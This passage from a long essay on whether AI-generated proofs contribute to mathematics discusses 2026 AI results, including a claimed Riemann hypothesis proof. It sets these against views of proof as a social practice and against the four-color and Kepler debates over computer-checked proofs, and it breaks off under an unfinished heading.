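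The unit distance solution fits this description, but it also gave people a tool. Schneier on Security suggests that an expert in algebraic number theory who set out to refute the conjecture would probably have succeeded, but that such experts had no particular reason to try. The two subjects were already partly connected, because Erdős had used the Gaussian integers himself, and the model's contribution was to extend that connection. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted the core of the proof only a week later and disproved another major conjecture. That is good evidence of a contribution under this criterion, because they reused the idea on a different problem.

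In April, mathematicians at Carnegie Mellon published a proof in Ramsey theory that is harder to judge. The Decoder reports that they combined a SAT solver, code written by language models and a formal check. A SAT solver takes a list of yes-or-no conditions and either finds a way to satisfy them all or shows that none exists. To find R(3), for example, we can start with six points, which have 15 lines and 20 triangles. Each triangle gives two conditions, that it isn't all red and that it isn't all blue. The solver shows that no coloring satisfies all 40. For five points it finds one that works, such as a red pentagon with a blue star inside, so R(3) is 6. Others can copy the team's method, and the team believes its work belongs to a "golden age" of human-computer mathematics that Gowers predicted in 2000. But a search like this doesn't usually produce an idea about graphs that someone could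 use without a computer.

The October results have had more varied uses. A few days after the release, Roberts (2026) described in *What even is mathematical output?* how people were mining the documents for insights and improving on the results. One bound, on the complexity of a multiplication algorithm, was "dropping rapidly", mostly through posts on social media. Such improvements show that other people can use a method, but they are weak evidence that it has other uses.

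The strongest candidate is the theorem about the zeros of the zeta function, which comes close to meeting Gowers's standard. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes one mathematician who calls its implications "staggering", and reports that human experts have unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. The theorem went far beyond previous results, which gave no bound of this kind, and its central idea was the starting point for the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis six weeks later. It's less clear that the method was utterly new, because it resembles the one Stepanov used for function fields. But mathematicians had wanted to carry such arguments over to whole numbers for decades and hadn't managed it.

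Opinions differ on how new the ideas in the Riemann proof are. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and that two other number theorists, Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano, discuss what its new ideas could open up. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador, who says he isn't a mathematician, writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, and compares Claude's approach to the chess computer Deep Blue's search through moves. That comparison doesn't fit very well with the announcement that Mowshowitz reprints, in which Alpöge describes combining two quite different ideas, one of them "new and shocking".

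Zador also recalls Terence Tao saying in March that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. The proof seems to have needed such a connection. Stepanov's method and theta lifts were both decades old, and the new step was to use a chain of lifts in place of a repeated root.

The main reuse of the method so far is Axiom's extension of it to whole families of number fields. A number field consists of the ordinary fractions, some extra numbers such as √2, and everything we can make from them by arithmetic. Each field has its own zeta function and its own version of the Riemann hypothesis. Axiom's result is still conditional on three published theorems, and Alpöge had already said he expected the method to work in these cases. Its use in an unrelated problem would be stronger evidence of its value.

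### Alpöge and Gangloff on missing concepts

Alpöge thinks the proof leaves more to understand. McBurnett quotes him as saying that when something is really difficult, "our setup is just dumb at the moment", and reports that for him the real lesson is that we still lack the right concepts. The Jacobian counterexample is a small example of this, because its determinant takes much less work to compute in better-chosen variables than in the original ones.

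Finding the right definitions can take more work than proving the theorem they lead to. Bessis says that the proof of his second-best theorem is only a few pages of fairly ordinary group theory once the preliminaries are right, and that the preliminaries are easier still. Finding them exhausted him so much that he never submitted the paper. By Alpöge's reasoning, if a proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes millions of lines of code, that may be a sign that nobody has found the right definitions yet.

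Gangloff approaches concepts differently, by asking what kinds of creativity mathematics involves. Some problems need only an example, while others need a new kind of object. His model case is Évariste Galois. By 1824 Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no general formula with roots solves every equation of degree five. Some of these equations can still be solved with roots, such as x⁵ − 2 = 0, while others, such as x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, cannot. More examples would never have explained the difference. Galois explained it by attaching to each equation a group, the set of allowed rearrangements of its solutions.

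Gangloff argues that today's AI systems recombine moves they have already learned, so they can search for examples of a known kind but can't invent a new kind of object, however much computing power they have. He calls this a bet he could lose, and offers a rough test for settling it that works only in hindsight. A new example tends to be long and specific to its problem, while a new concept tends to be short and lets people prove things they couldn't prove before.

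Alpöge and Gangloff agree that concepts matter most, but Alpöge gives more credit to a long proof, because even one with no new concept shows where one is missing and gives people something to work from. The Riemann proof is hard to place on Gangloff's scale because its code is enormous, while the idea that a theta lift can stand in for a repeated root takes one sentence to state. If people start using that idea on problems far from the Riemann hypothesis, it will look much more like a new concept. Gangloff wrote his essay in August, before the proof came out. Two weeks after the proof, it's too early to say who is right.

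### Most human papers fail this test

One objection is that the criterion is too demanding, because if it rules out AI proofs with no new method, it also rules out most papers by human mathematicians. A typical paper extends a known result a little with known methods, and hardly anyone uses it again. Gowers admits that many results in his own field will be completely forgotten, and that this is equally true of every other branch of mathematics.

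Ethan Sussman (2026), in *Only Anatevka*, makes much the same complaint as M. Levent Doğan, that mathematicians blame AI for a problem with their own incentives. He discusses a petition warning that AI results may force people to abandon their projects on the same problems, even if their approaches would have brought additional insights. "Forced by whom?" he asks, arguing that mathematicians could go on rewarding the slower projects if they really valued the insights.

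The best reply is to treat the criterion as a scale. A paper that improves one bound adds a little, whoever wrote it, while Erdős's coin-flip argument added a great deal. This means giving up the idea that human work belongs in a higher category just because people did it. On this scale, the unit distance proof ranks well above most papers that people published in 2026.

The scale also has to allow for reading time. A modest human paper usually has a few specialist readers, who can judge whether it contains anything useful. When several hundred results arrive on one day, some good methods may go unnoticed because nobody has time to read the proofs. Gowers cites Michael Atiyah's observation that the results that last are those people can organize and explain concisely, because there is too much mathematics for anyone to remember it all, as was already the case in the 1970s.

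### Whether a counterexample can pass

Counterexamples seem to have a particular disadvantage because they show that a conjecture is false, which Benjamin Collas compared to pruning a branch. Many of the best-known AI results up to August were counterexamples, so one might conclude that AI is good at the kind of result that contributes least.

But many counterexamples have contributed a lot. For some two thousand years people tried to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other assumptions. They failed because there is a consistent geometry in which those assumptions hold and the postulate is false, and that geometry became a subject of its own. Erdős's coloring argument also contributed a lot, though it too only shows that something exists.

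Gowers gives a more recent case. Mathematicians wanted to know how different two symmetric convex shapes in n dimensions can be, by a measure that ignores stretching and rotating. A theorem of Fritz John implies that the difference is never more than n. For familiar shapes, such as cubes and balls, it is only about √n. In 1981 Efim Gluskin built shapes with randomly chosen corners and showed that two of them typically differ by at least a fixed fraction of n. Gowers calls the idea "beautiful and highly influential". Its influence came from Gluskin's method of constructing the shapes, since nobody needed those particular shapes for anything else.

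On this view, a counterexample can count as a contribution if people can learn from how it was made. It may be hard to find out how an AI system made one, especially if the system tried many possibilities and only the one that worked was published. In the Jacobian case, people have recovered some of the method from the counterexample itself, by splitting the map into two simpler ones whose determinants multiply to a constant. Each step involves fractions, but they cancel in the end.

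Mathematicians could try to build other maps this way, most obviously for the unsolved two-dimensional case of the conjecture. They couldn't just copy the formula, because the three-variable map has degree 7, and Tzuong-Tsieng Moh showed in 1983 that a two-variable counterexample would need a degree above 100.

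## The view that mathematics is something people do together

Under the participation criterion, contributing to mathematics means taking part in it with other people. A mathematician makes a claim, answers questions about it, admits mistakes, teaches the ideas and builds on other people's work. A proof is one part of this exchange, so we can't fully judge it without knowing who offered it and what they did afterwards.

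*Mathematicians need to act*, by a percolation theorist who writes as tasmin, describes some of the habits that the exchange depends on. Mathematicians take care to credit one another, and some even label an original proof "folklore" because they think its techniques belong to everyone. They also admit it when they are wrong, and tasmin has seen someone argue for an hour and then concede at once on hearing a valid argument. And they teach each other their methods, unlike the 16th-century Italian mathematicians who kept theirs secret to win public contests.

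### How people come to believe a theorem

The best-known account of proof as a social activity comes from an argument about software. In the 1970s, some computer scientists wanted to prove programs correct by formal logic, taking mathematics as their model. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) replied that mathematicians don't come to believe theorems through formal logic.

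De Millo and his colleagues call a proof "a message". In their account, somebody who has just found one tells friends about it, and thinks again if they are unimpressed. If the idea survives, the author writes it up, circulates a draft and sends it to a journal. Later, readers restate the proof in their own terms, generalize the theorem and use it elsewhere. In 1964, for example, Paul Cohen proved a theorem in set theory with a technique called forcing, which hardly anyone understood at the time. Other people recast it in algebraic language and connected it with familiar ideas in logic, and by 1979 graduate students were learning it routinely. De Millo and his colleagues think that mathematicians treat a theorem as established only after this kind of use.

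Their evidence comes largely from mistakes, which other mathematicians usually correct without formal logic. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color theorem stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In a later case, American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's. Then a third group reached the American result by a different method, and the Japanese group went back to consider the problem further.

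De Millo and colleagues thought that formal proofs could never become part of this process, because nobody can really read one or tell a friend about it. They wrote that a person either "believes them blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all". But many mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof within days, although nobody had read its 17 million lines of Lean code. They had good reason to, because dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written programs had checked it.

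The general argument already looked weaker by 2009, when *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) reexamined it. By then people had formally verified a compiler, parts of operating systems and the four-color theorem. People trust compilers to translate programs into machine instructions without reading those instructions, and Asperti and his colleagues expected them to come to trust formal proofs in the same way. They also pointed out that even the shortest proofs of some short statements are extremely long, and that no formula limits how long. Mathematicians who accepted only proofs they could explain to a friend in the hall would have to give up some theorems.

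The computer scientist Leslie Lamport had objected much earlier. In a note on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, he writes that De Millo and colleagues made excellent observations, but he thinks a few red herrings led them to the wrong conclusions about verification. Lipton (2019) recalls in *A Polemical Overreach?* that when an editor chose the paper for a collection of classics that year, one of the editor's colleagues still accused it of "polemical overreach".

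But Asperti and colleagues agree that proof is unavoidably social, and they want formal checking to support its social side. The Riemann proof fits their view well. Programs checked the steps, but people had to vet Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, write the file that states the theorem and decide which checkers to trust. So formal checking has taken over one job that De Millo and colleagues gave to the community, checking the steps. People still have to restate the theorem, generalize it and connect it with other subjects, and they have yet to do most of that work for the Riemann proof.

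### Weinreich's case for total opposition

De Millo and colleagues explain how a theorem becomes believable. The participation criterion also depends on the premise that the exchange between mathematicians is worth having for its own sake, and not only because it catches errors. Max Weinreich, who works in algebraic dynamics at Baruch College, argues for this premise in the essay he first drafted in late July 2026, which calls for total opposition to AI in mathematics.

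Weinreich starts from Thurston's remark that mathematicians treat the practice of mathematics as an end in itself. He gives four pieces of evidence:

- Mathematicians get invitations to speak about whatever they proved last, however important it was.
- Graduate students have to write good papers but can choose what the papers are about.
- People value difficult problems such as the Riemann hypothesis partly because they lead to more research.
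- The importance of a problem often puts people off competing to solve it.

He compares mathematicians to athletes, whose job is not quite to win but to play their sport well.

These facts fit his view but don't establish it. Conference organizers may ask about the latest theorem because the audience hasn't heard it, and people may avoid famous problems because they expect to fail. The third point even suggests that people want the research a problem leads to, which could mean the results of that research.

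According to Weinreich, even if the point of mathematics is its practice, universities judge mathematicians by their papers because a paper certifies that its author practiced mathematics at the deepest level and came to understand something completely. Similarly, marathon times are informative because the runners had to run. If the organizers allowed cars, the times would improve, but nobody could learn anything about the runners from them. Weinreich thinks AI does the same to papers, because it lets people produce them without the practice that papers used to measure.

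His main example is an experiment by Ronnie Cheng, who finished a paper in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics, in June. Before releasing it, Cheng gave the project to an AI system called Danus, which had no access to his work. According to Cheng and two colleagues, Danus solved the problem and wrote an equivalent proof. Cheng's proof is evidence that he understands the subject, but the one from Danus isn't evidence that anybody does. A reader who saw only the text might not know which was which.

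Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, draws almost the opposite conclusion from what AI can do. He wants evaluators to give no credit for anything in a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Under that rule, Cheng might get very little credit for his proof, although he did the work. Weinreich thinks the work is exactly what deserves recognition, and he expects the best mathematicians to avoid AI so that they can keep showing their value to one another.

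Weinreich also has ethical reasons, which are independent of his view of practice. He thinks AI companies use mathematics to advertise a technology that could cause disasters, and that the public will blame the mathematicians who helped. He wants departments to reserve some jobs for mathematicians who avoid AI and to give AI-free papers more weight in promotion. He would also let people earn part ownership of a paper by showing that they understand it.

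### The Association for Human Mathematics

About 150 mathematicians wrote to Weinreich in the six weeks after he first circulated the essay. On September 9, the day after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, more than 100 people launched the Association for Human Mathematics. In its founding announcement, the group says its main goal is to protect mathematics "from the jaws of AI companies" (Association for Human Mathematics, 2026). It has working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policy.

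According to the Association for Human Mathematics' *Members* page, people who join publicly promise not to give commercial AI companies their labor, knowledge, advice or publicity, and not to publish mathematical texts generated by AI models, including referee reports and lecture notes. They can also promise not to use AI in research at all. In early October, 532 of the 808 members had done so. The other 276 could still ask a model for a proof, as long as they wrote the paper themselves. The membership is small next to the thousands of people who signed the Fields medallists' declaration, but joining requires more commitment than signing.

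A day after OpenAI's October release, the association published its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), which Tao reposted on his blog. The statement calls the release of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and denies that the release advanced mathematics. The association objects that mathematicians hadn't asked for the work and that OpenAI had ignored its advisers. Nine mathematicians, including Gowers and Vakil, had formed the independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence after OpenAI approached some of them. According to the association, the group began its first advice by saying that AI companies should not test advanced problems on internal models.

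The claim that the release didn't advance mathematics is hard to defend under the other criteria, because the release included the theorem about the zeros of the zeta function, which experts have since worked through. The claim makes more sense under the participation criterion, which depends partly on how people release a result. If a number theorist had published that theorem alone in an ordinary paper and spent the autumn answering questions about it, most of the association's complaints wouldn't apply, although the mathematics would be the same.

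### Harris's criticism of mechanized mathematics

Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University who helped write the Leiden Declaration, has criticized the mechanization of mathematics for years. In a June essay for Boston Review, he describes mathematics as one of the few remaining kinds of unalienated labor, meaning work that people do because they like it and whose results don't belong to an employer. He also calls it a gift economy. Mathematicians want reasons why things are true, and Harris thinks a reason counts as mathematics only if it is freely available to everyone.

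He contrasts this with an email that the company Handshake AI sent to people in his department in January, offering senior researchers between $185 and $400 an hour to help train an AI model. But the results would belong to the company that had commissioned the project, and the researchers would probably never learn which company that was.

Harris doubts that formal proofs help much with what he values. When Hales finished the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, he told New Scientist that the referees' opinion of its correctness no longer mattered. Harris remarks that nobody claimed the formalization had made anyone wiser. In *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, a post on his blog Silicon Reckoner, Harris says he considered forbidding people to formalize his future papers. Hales told him this would be irresponsible, because it could encourage carelessness that leads to collapsing bridges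 and crashing planes. Harris thought that very unlikely. He was concerned with mathematicians' right to decide what happens to their work, rather than with the people outside mathematics whom Hales had in mind.

Harris accepts the use of computers in mathematics. He credits calculations on a 1960s machine with 5 kilobytes of memory for one of the most influential conjectures in number theory, and he approves of small AI projects that don't depend on commercial products. Much of his criticism is therefore about who controls the technology, and it would have less force against a publicly owned AI system whose results were all freely available.

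He raises one problem that public ownership wouldn't solve. Andrew Blumberg, who helped run First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems, told him that readers usually assume a mathematician offers a proof in good faith, because mathematicians care about their reputations. A machine isn't constrained by reputation and can keep producing wrong proofs forever.

### Who is taking part

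Suppose an AI system posts a correct proof, and the company then shuts the system down, so nobody can question it. The system has made a claim but done nothing else on the list of what participants do. Under the participation criterion, it has contributed nothing yet, though the proof may become part of a contribution once a person studies it and takes responsibility for it.

A defender of this verdict has to explain why it doesn't also apply to proofs by people who have died. Évariste Galois died after a duel in 1832, aged 20, and couldn't answer questions about the work on equations that Joseph Liouville published 14 years later. But Galois had submitted his work to the Paris Academy, and on the night before the duel he wrote to a friend, asking him to get Carl Jacobi or Gauss to say publicly how important his theorems were. He took part for as long as he could, and Liouville then took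 over presenting the work. The criterion can allow for this if it requires only that someone answer for a proof, whether or not the person who found it is still available.

Suppose the system stays online and answers every question well. It explains each step at the level the reader needs, and when somebody finds a mistake, it admits the mistake and repairs the proof. It then does most of what we ask of a colleague, and more patiently than many colleagues would. If these activities define participation, the AI takes part, and the criterion gives us no reason to dismiss its proofs.

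People who want to exclude AI have to say what it still lacks. Blumberg's remark suggests that a participant needs something to lose. If the Riemann proof had failed, Alpöge's and Anthropic's reputations would have suffered, but Claude would not have lost a job or a friend. Harris adds that an author has to intend to be one, and he asks why an autonomous AI would want to be a mathematician rather than a ballet dancer. Reputation matters partly because it helps readers decide whom to trust, and an AI system can earn that trust through a good record. Intention is harder to replace, but also harder to detect. Harris openly assumes that mathematics is a human practice, and a reader who doesn't share that assumption has little reason to exclude an AI that behaves like a good colleague.

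A person who submits a proof they can't explain fares worse than this AI. Suppose a referee asks why the fourth lemma holds, and the author pastes the question into a chatbot and sends back the reply. Weinreich describes a well-known chess trick in which a novice plays two grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other, and copies each one's moves into the other game. The novice is sure of either a win and a loss or two draws, but a win wouldn't show any skill at chess. The author is also only passing messages between the referee and the chatbot, so being human isn't enough for taking part in mathematics.

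But people don't need to fully understand a proof to take part. Alpöge, for example, can explain the strategy of the Riemann proof without having mastered all the theory behind it. When a paper has many authors, none of them needs to be able to explain all of it, as long as somebody can answer for each part.

### Whether the results matter more than the activity

Doing mathematics with other people may be valuable without being what makes a theorem valuable. Robin's inequality gives the same bound to anyone who needs one on σ(n), whoever proved it. This is a problem for Weinreich's comparison with athletes, because engineers and cryptographers use theorems, while hardly anyone outside a sport needs the score.

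One reply is that few outsiders use most pure mathematics either. A blog post by tasmin borrows an argument from Marcel Goh, a doctoral student at McGill University. Goh argues that a doctor ought to use an AI tool that lets her diagnose twice as many patients, and more accurately, but that an artist has no duty to use AI to finish an illustration in a day instead of a week. Goh and tasmin think most pure mathematicians are more like the artist. This is a good argument that mathematicians needn't use AI, but it doesn't show that a theorem is worth less if someone used AI to prove it.

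The better reply is that the activity helps to produce the results. At the time of the post, tasmin had a promising strategy for proving a theorem, which would take a person three to six months and about 70 pages to write up. It used to be safe to describe such a plan to colleagues, because stealing it would have been a lot of work and in poor taste. Now a frontier model could perhaps write up the result for $200, which is a reason to keep the plan quiet. If many people keep quiet, they will lose the conversations in which colleagues spot errors and suggest better ideas. This is one person's prediction, but it gives even people who care only about results a reason to protect those conversations, though only for as long as they produce results that people couldn't get more easily elsewhere.

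### Liam Price and Erdős problem 1196

AI can also bring people into mathematics. In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a problem from a website that collects Erdős's questions. He told Scientific American, in *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, that he hadn't known what the problem was.

The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. Each number n gets a score of 1/(n ln n), so 6 scores about 0.093. Erdős showed that the total score of a primitive set can't exceed a fixed limit. In 2022 Jared Lichtman proved that the set of all primes has the highest total, about 1.64. The open question was whether the highest possible total approaches 1 as the smallest number allowed grows.

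The model took about 80 minutes to find a proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. The proof uses a Markov chain, which is a random walk where each step depends only on the current position. In outline, we start at a very large number and keep dividing by a randomly chosen prime, or power of a prime, that divides the current number. From 12, for example, we can go to 6, 4 or 3. Each number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of visiting each member therefore add up to at most 1. With the right odds for each step, the chance of visiting a large number n is very close to its score, 1/(n ln n), so the total score can't be much more than 1.

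Price sent the output to Kevin Barreto, a second-year undergraduate at Cambridge, who saw that it might be important and told experts. Physics World reports in *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) that Lichtman called the argument a "Book Proof", Erdős's term for a proof so elegant that God would have written it down. But Lichtman described the model's raw text as "quite poor", and an expert had to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Tao shortened the proof, and Price and Barreto coauthored a paper with six others explaining it.

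Amateurs took part in research before AI. In 2022 David Smith, a retired print technician, found a shape whose copies can cover a floor only in a pattern that never repeats, and he wrote a paper about it with three mathematicians and computer scientists. Smith had played with shapes for years, while Price had typed one prompt. Under the participation criterion, Price contributed less than Smith, but he still contributed by posting the proof in public and passing it to someone who could judge it. The experts contributed more than Price by making sense of the AI's text and taking responsibility for it.

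The Association for Human Mathematics doubts that corporate AI will ever make mathematics more democratic, and says anyone who expects that should "think again". Price's case supports that doubt a little, since an AI researcher gave him his subscription and one company controls the model he used. But the association admits only people in the research community at graduate level and above, so neither Price nor Barreto would have qualified that April. If taking part is what matters, a tool that brought both of them into a collaboration with Tao did some good.

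### Whether mathematicians can refuse

Many of Weinreich's opponents think mathematicians will have to use AI. In July Gowers wrote that mathematicians should probably accept that AI is changing their subject and try to get the most good and the least harm out of it. Weinreich calls this attitude determinism and finds it in both Tao, who is hopeful about AI, and Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who is worried about it. Weinreich replies that mathematicians govern their own field and can change what it rewards. Similarly, tasmin writes that the existence of a technology doesn't oblige anyone to use it.

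Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) places Weinreich at one extreme of the debate and warns that people who hope AI can never pose problems, explain results or build theories will be disappointed. The warning is probably right, but it doesn't refute Weinreich, because his argument depends on AI being good at writing papers. If AI could only imitate papers badly, papers would still certify their authors.

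Enforcement is a more serious problem. Chess survived programs that beat every human player, partly because tournaments can ban the programs and watch the players. A mathematician may work on a paper at home for a year, and Cheng's experiment suggests that nobody could tell from the finished proof whether a person had found it. A department that reserves jobs for people who avoid AI would have to rely on their word, or question them in person long enough to find out what they understand. It might also publish less than other departments, which would make the policy hard to keep unless they adopted it too.

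Refusal also can't stop companies from solving open problems. Companies need mathematicians to check and explain results, as tasmin points out, but some mathematicians will always be willing to help. Volunteers built the library that the Riemann proof depended on, but it is public. Weinreich seems to accept part of this, since he hopes only that departments can ensure human mathematicians "at least persist as a minority".

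## Whether a proof that nobody can follow is a proof

The four views above mostly assume that Alpöge's Lean file is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and differ over what it adds to mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede doubt that the word "proof" fits a file that no person can follow. Philosophers have argued about this since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem with the help of a computer.

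### How the four-color proof works

To prove that four colors are enough for any map, Appel and Haken followed the plan of Alfred Kempe's failed 1879 proof. They assumed that some maps need five colors and considered one with as few countries as possible, so that four colors are enough for every smaller map. They then needed a list of patterns such that every map contains at least one of them, but this smallest five-color map can't contain any. Such a list contradicts the assumption, so no map needs five colors.

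The simplest useful pattern is a country with three neighbors. If that country is blank, four colors are enough for the rest of the map. The neighbors use at most three of them, which leaves one for the blank country.

Four neighbors are harder because they may use all four colors, say red, blue, green and yellow in clockwise order. In that case, Kempe recolored part of the map. If a chain of red and green countries links the red neighbor to the green one, it separates the blue neighbor from the yellow one. We can then swap blue and yellow everywhere on the blue neighbor's side, which turns that neighbor yellow and frees blue for the blank country. If there is no such chain, we can swap red and green in the red neighbor and every country connected to it through red and green countries, which frees red.

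Every map has a country with five or fewer neighbors, and Kempe's argument failed only when that country had exactly five. Appel and Haken replaced that case with 1,482 larger patterns.

To show that every map contains one of their patterns, they used a kind of bookkeeping called discharging. Give each country a charge of 6 minus the number of its neighbors. If three countries meet at every corner, and we count the sea as a country, the charges always add up to 12. The six faces of a cube, for example, have four neighbors each, and 6 × 2 = 12. Now suppose that no country has fewer than five neighbors, and let each country with five give a fifth of a unit to every neighbor that has seven or more. The total is still 12, so some country still has a positive charge. There are four cases:

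- A country with eight neighbors starts at −2 and gains at most 8/5, so it can't be positive. Larger ones can't be either.
- A country with seven neighbors starts at −1, so it is positive only if at least six of its neighbors gave it charge. Two of those six must be next to each other, and both have five neighbors.
- A country with six neighbors starts at 0 and receives nothing.
- A country with five neighbors is positive only if it kept some charge, which means that one of its own neighbors has five or six.

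So every such map contains a country with five neighbors next to one with five or six. Nobody can rule out patterns this small by recoloring, so Appel and Haken changed their rules about 500 times, until a computer could rule out every pattern that remained.

The computer did the recoloring. A pattern can have a ring of up to 14 countries around it, and a ring of 14 can be colored with four colors in about 200,000 essentially different ways. In a typical case, the program had to show that each of these colorings extends to the countries inside, if necessary after swaps like Kempe's. The recoloring took 1,200 hours on three computers. Appel and Haken also analyzed some 10,000 neighborhoods by hand. The journal's referees checked the handwritten part from the authors' notes and checked the rest with an independent program.

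Appel recalled that an early talk about the proof of the four-color theorem split the audience by age (Secco and Pereira, 2017, *Proofs Versus Experiments*). People over 40 couldn't believe that a proof by computer was correct, and people under 40 couldn't believe that 700 pages of hand calculation were correct. The doubts about the hand calculation had some basis, since a student named Ulrich Schmidt found an error in it in the 1980s, which Appel and Haken corrected and considered minor.

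Mathematicians still have no proof of the four-color theorem that a person can check without a computer. A 1997 proof uses 633 patterns, and Georges Gonthier formalized the theorem in 2005. In March 2026 a team of six published a proof that uses 8,202 patterns and gives a much faster way to color large maps, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026). Carsten Thomassen, a team member, still wants a proof that doesn't use a computer and says he will never stop thinking about it.

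### Tymoczko's argument that the proof was an experiment

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken had changed the meaning of the word "proof". As Secco and Pereira reconstruct it, his argument has four steps:

1. A proof is convincing, surveyable and formalizable. Surveyable means that a person can go through it and check it.
2. The four-color proof is convincing and formalizable but not surveyable, because checking the computer's work by hand would take more than a lifetime.
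3. People therefore accept the proof because they trust the computer, and that trust rests on evidence about machines and programs, like trust in a laboratory instrument.
4. So running the program was an experiment, and the four-color theorem is the first theorem that people know from experience and not by reasoning alone.

Tymoczko accepted the four-color theorem and concluded that the concept of proof had to change. He also thought mathematicians would have to give up the belief that their theorems are more certain than anything in natural science. In 1987 Stuart Shanker started from the same requirement that a proof be surveyable and concluded that there is no proof of the theorem, only an empirical solution to the four-color problem. De Toffoli and Duede's view of the Riemann proof is closer to Shanker's.

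Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko uses "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean checking every step and sometimes to mean taking in the proof as a whole. They borrow a distinction from O. Bradley Bassler, who calls a proof locally surveyable if a person can check each step and globally surveyable if a person can see why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. The four-color proof is not fully surveyable locally, but it is surveyable globally, since its plan fits on a page and specialists can follow all of the discharging.

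The Riemann proof did worse than the four-color proof on both counts when it came out. Nobody had read all the steps, and people had only a sketch of the strategy. So someone can accept the four-color proof and still doubt that the Riemann file is a proof.

### Replies to Tymoczko

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a mathematician produces a proof that is too hard for me to follow, it is still a proof. By the same reasoning, a computer's proof is a proof even if nobody can follow it, although people may reasonably worry that it is wrong. The comparison isn't perfect, because the mathematician can at least follow her own proof, and De Toffoli and Duede would say that this is what makes it a proof.

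Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in the same year that calculation had always involved experience. In 1903, for example, Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. Anyone who accepted the result had to believe that he had made no slip in what he wrote on the board. If such beliefs make a result empirical, then much of mathematics was empirical before computers, and the four-color proof changed nothing important.

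It may also be wrong to call a calculation an experiment. Shelley Stillwell, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, points out that an experiment can come out differently when repeated, but if a calculation does, we conclude that somebody made a mistake. Checking a Lean file is like a calculation in this respect. If one computer had rejected the Riemann file while all the others accepted it, people would have looked for a fault in that computer.

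Tyler Burge gave the most detailed reply in 1998, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) defends it. Burge compares computers to memory. Someone halfway through a proof may remember that she has already proved a certain lemma and go on. She doesn't first test how reliable her memory is, and her paper won't include a premise about it. She is entitled to rely on her memory unless she has reason to doubt it, and the result is still mathematical knowledge gained by reasoning.

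Burge thinks Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way. They knew exactly what it was doing at each stage, and it did what they would have done by hand given enough time. Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent. Burge contrasts the program with a genius whose reasoning nobody else understands. A good record can give us strong evidence that the genius is right, but not the kind of knowledge that Appel and Haken had.

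The logician Dag Prawitz agrees with Tymoczko that we know the four-color theorem partly from experience, but he denies that this makes the theorem doubtful. He thinks a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. This seems right, since how we come to know something is a separate question from how certain we can be of it. Most mathematicians who now accept the theorem have probably never considered how we come to know it.

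### The classification of finite simple groups and the Kepler conjecture

A proof can be too long for one person to survey even if no computer is involved. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem that classifies them places each in one of 18 infinite families or among 26 exceptions, and its proof takes up well over 10,000 pages in hundreds of articles. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but it had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed in 2004 with another 1,221 pages. Many mathematicians used the theorem in the meantime.

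Requiring that a group of people can survey a proof together is more plausible than requiring that one person can. Under the one-person requirement, the classification still had no proof after 2004, and few mathematicians would accept that. The classification meets the group requirement because specialists wrote and read each part. The computer's part of the four-color proof does not meet it, and neither did the Riemann file on the day it came out.

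The Kepler conjecture says that no way of stacking equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on extensive computation. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the calculations (Riehl, *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*). The *Annals of Mathematics* published the paper in 2005, and its full version has 339 pages and about 3 gigabytes of computer files. Hales then led a project called Flyspeck, which in 2014 finished a formal proof, checked by other computer programs, that removed the referees' doubts about the calculations.

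Klowden and Tao describe how mathematicians got used to such proofs. Authors began to publish code that others could run and extra data for cross-checks. They also confined the computation to a few clearly stated lemmas, so that people could read the rest in the usual way. Klowden and Tao think this moved the standards of proof closer to those of the natural sciences, which accept a well-reported experiment as a source of truth. Tymoczko had said something similar, but the change caused less trouble than he expected.

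These habits help less with the Riemann proof. In the four-color and Kepler proofs, people worked out the ideas and had a computer check the cases, so everyone knew which part nobody had read. In the Riemann proof, Claude wrote both the ideas and the routine steps, in the same 17 million lines.

### Why De Toffoli and Duede want proofs to be intelligible

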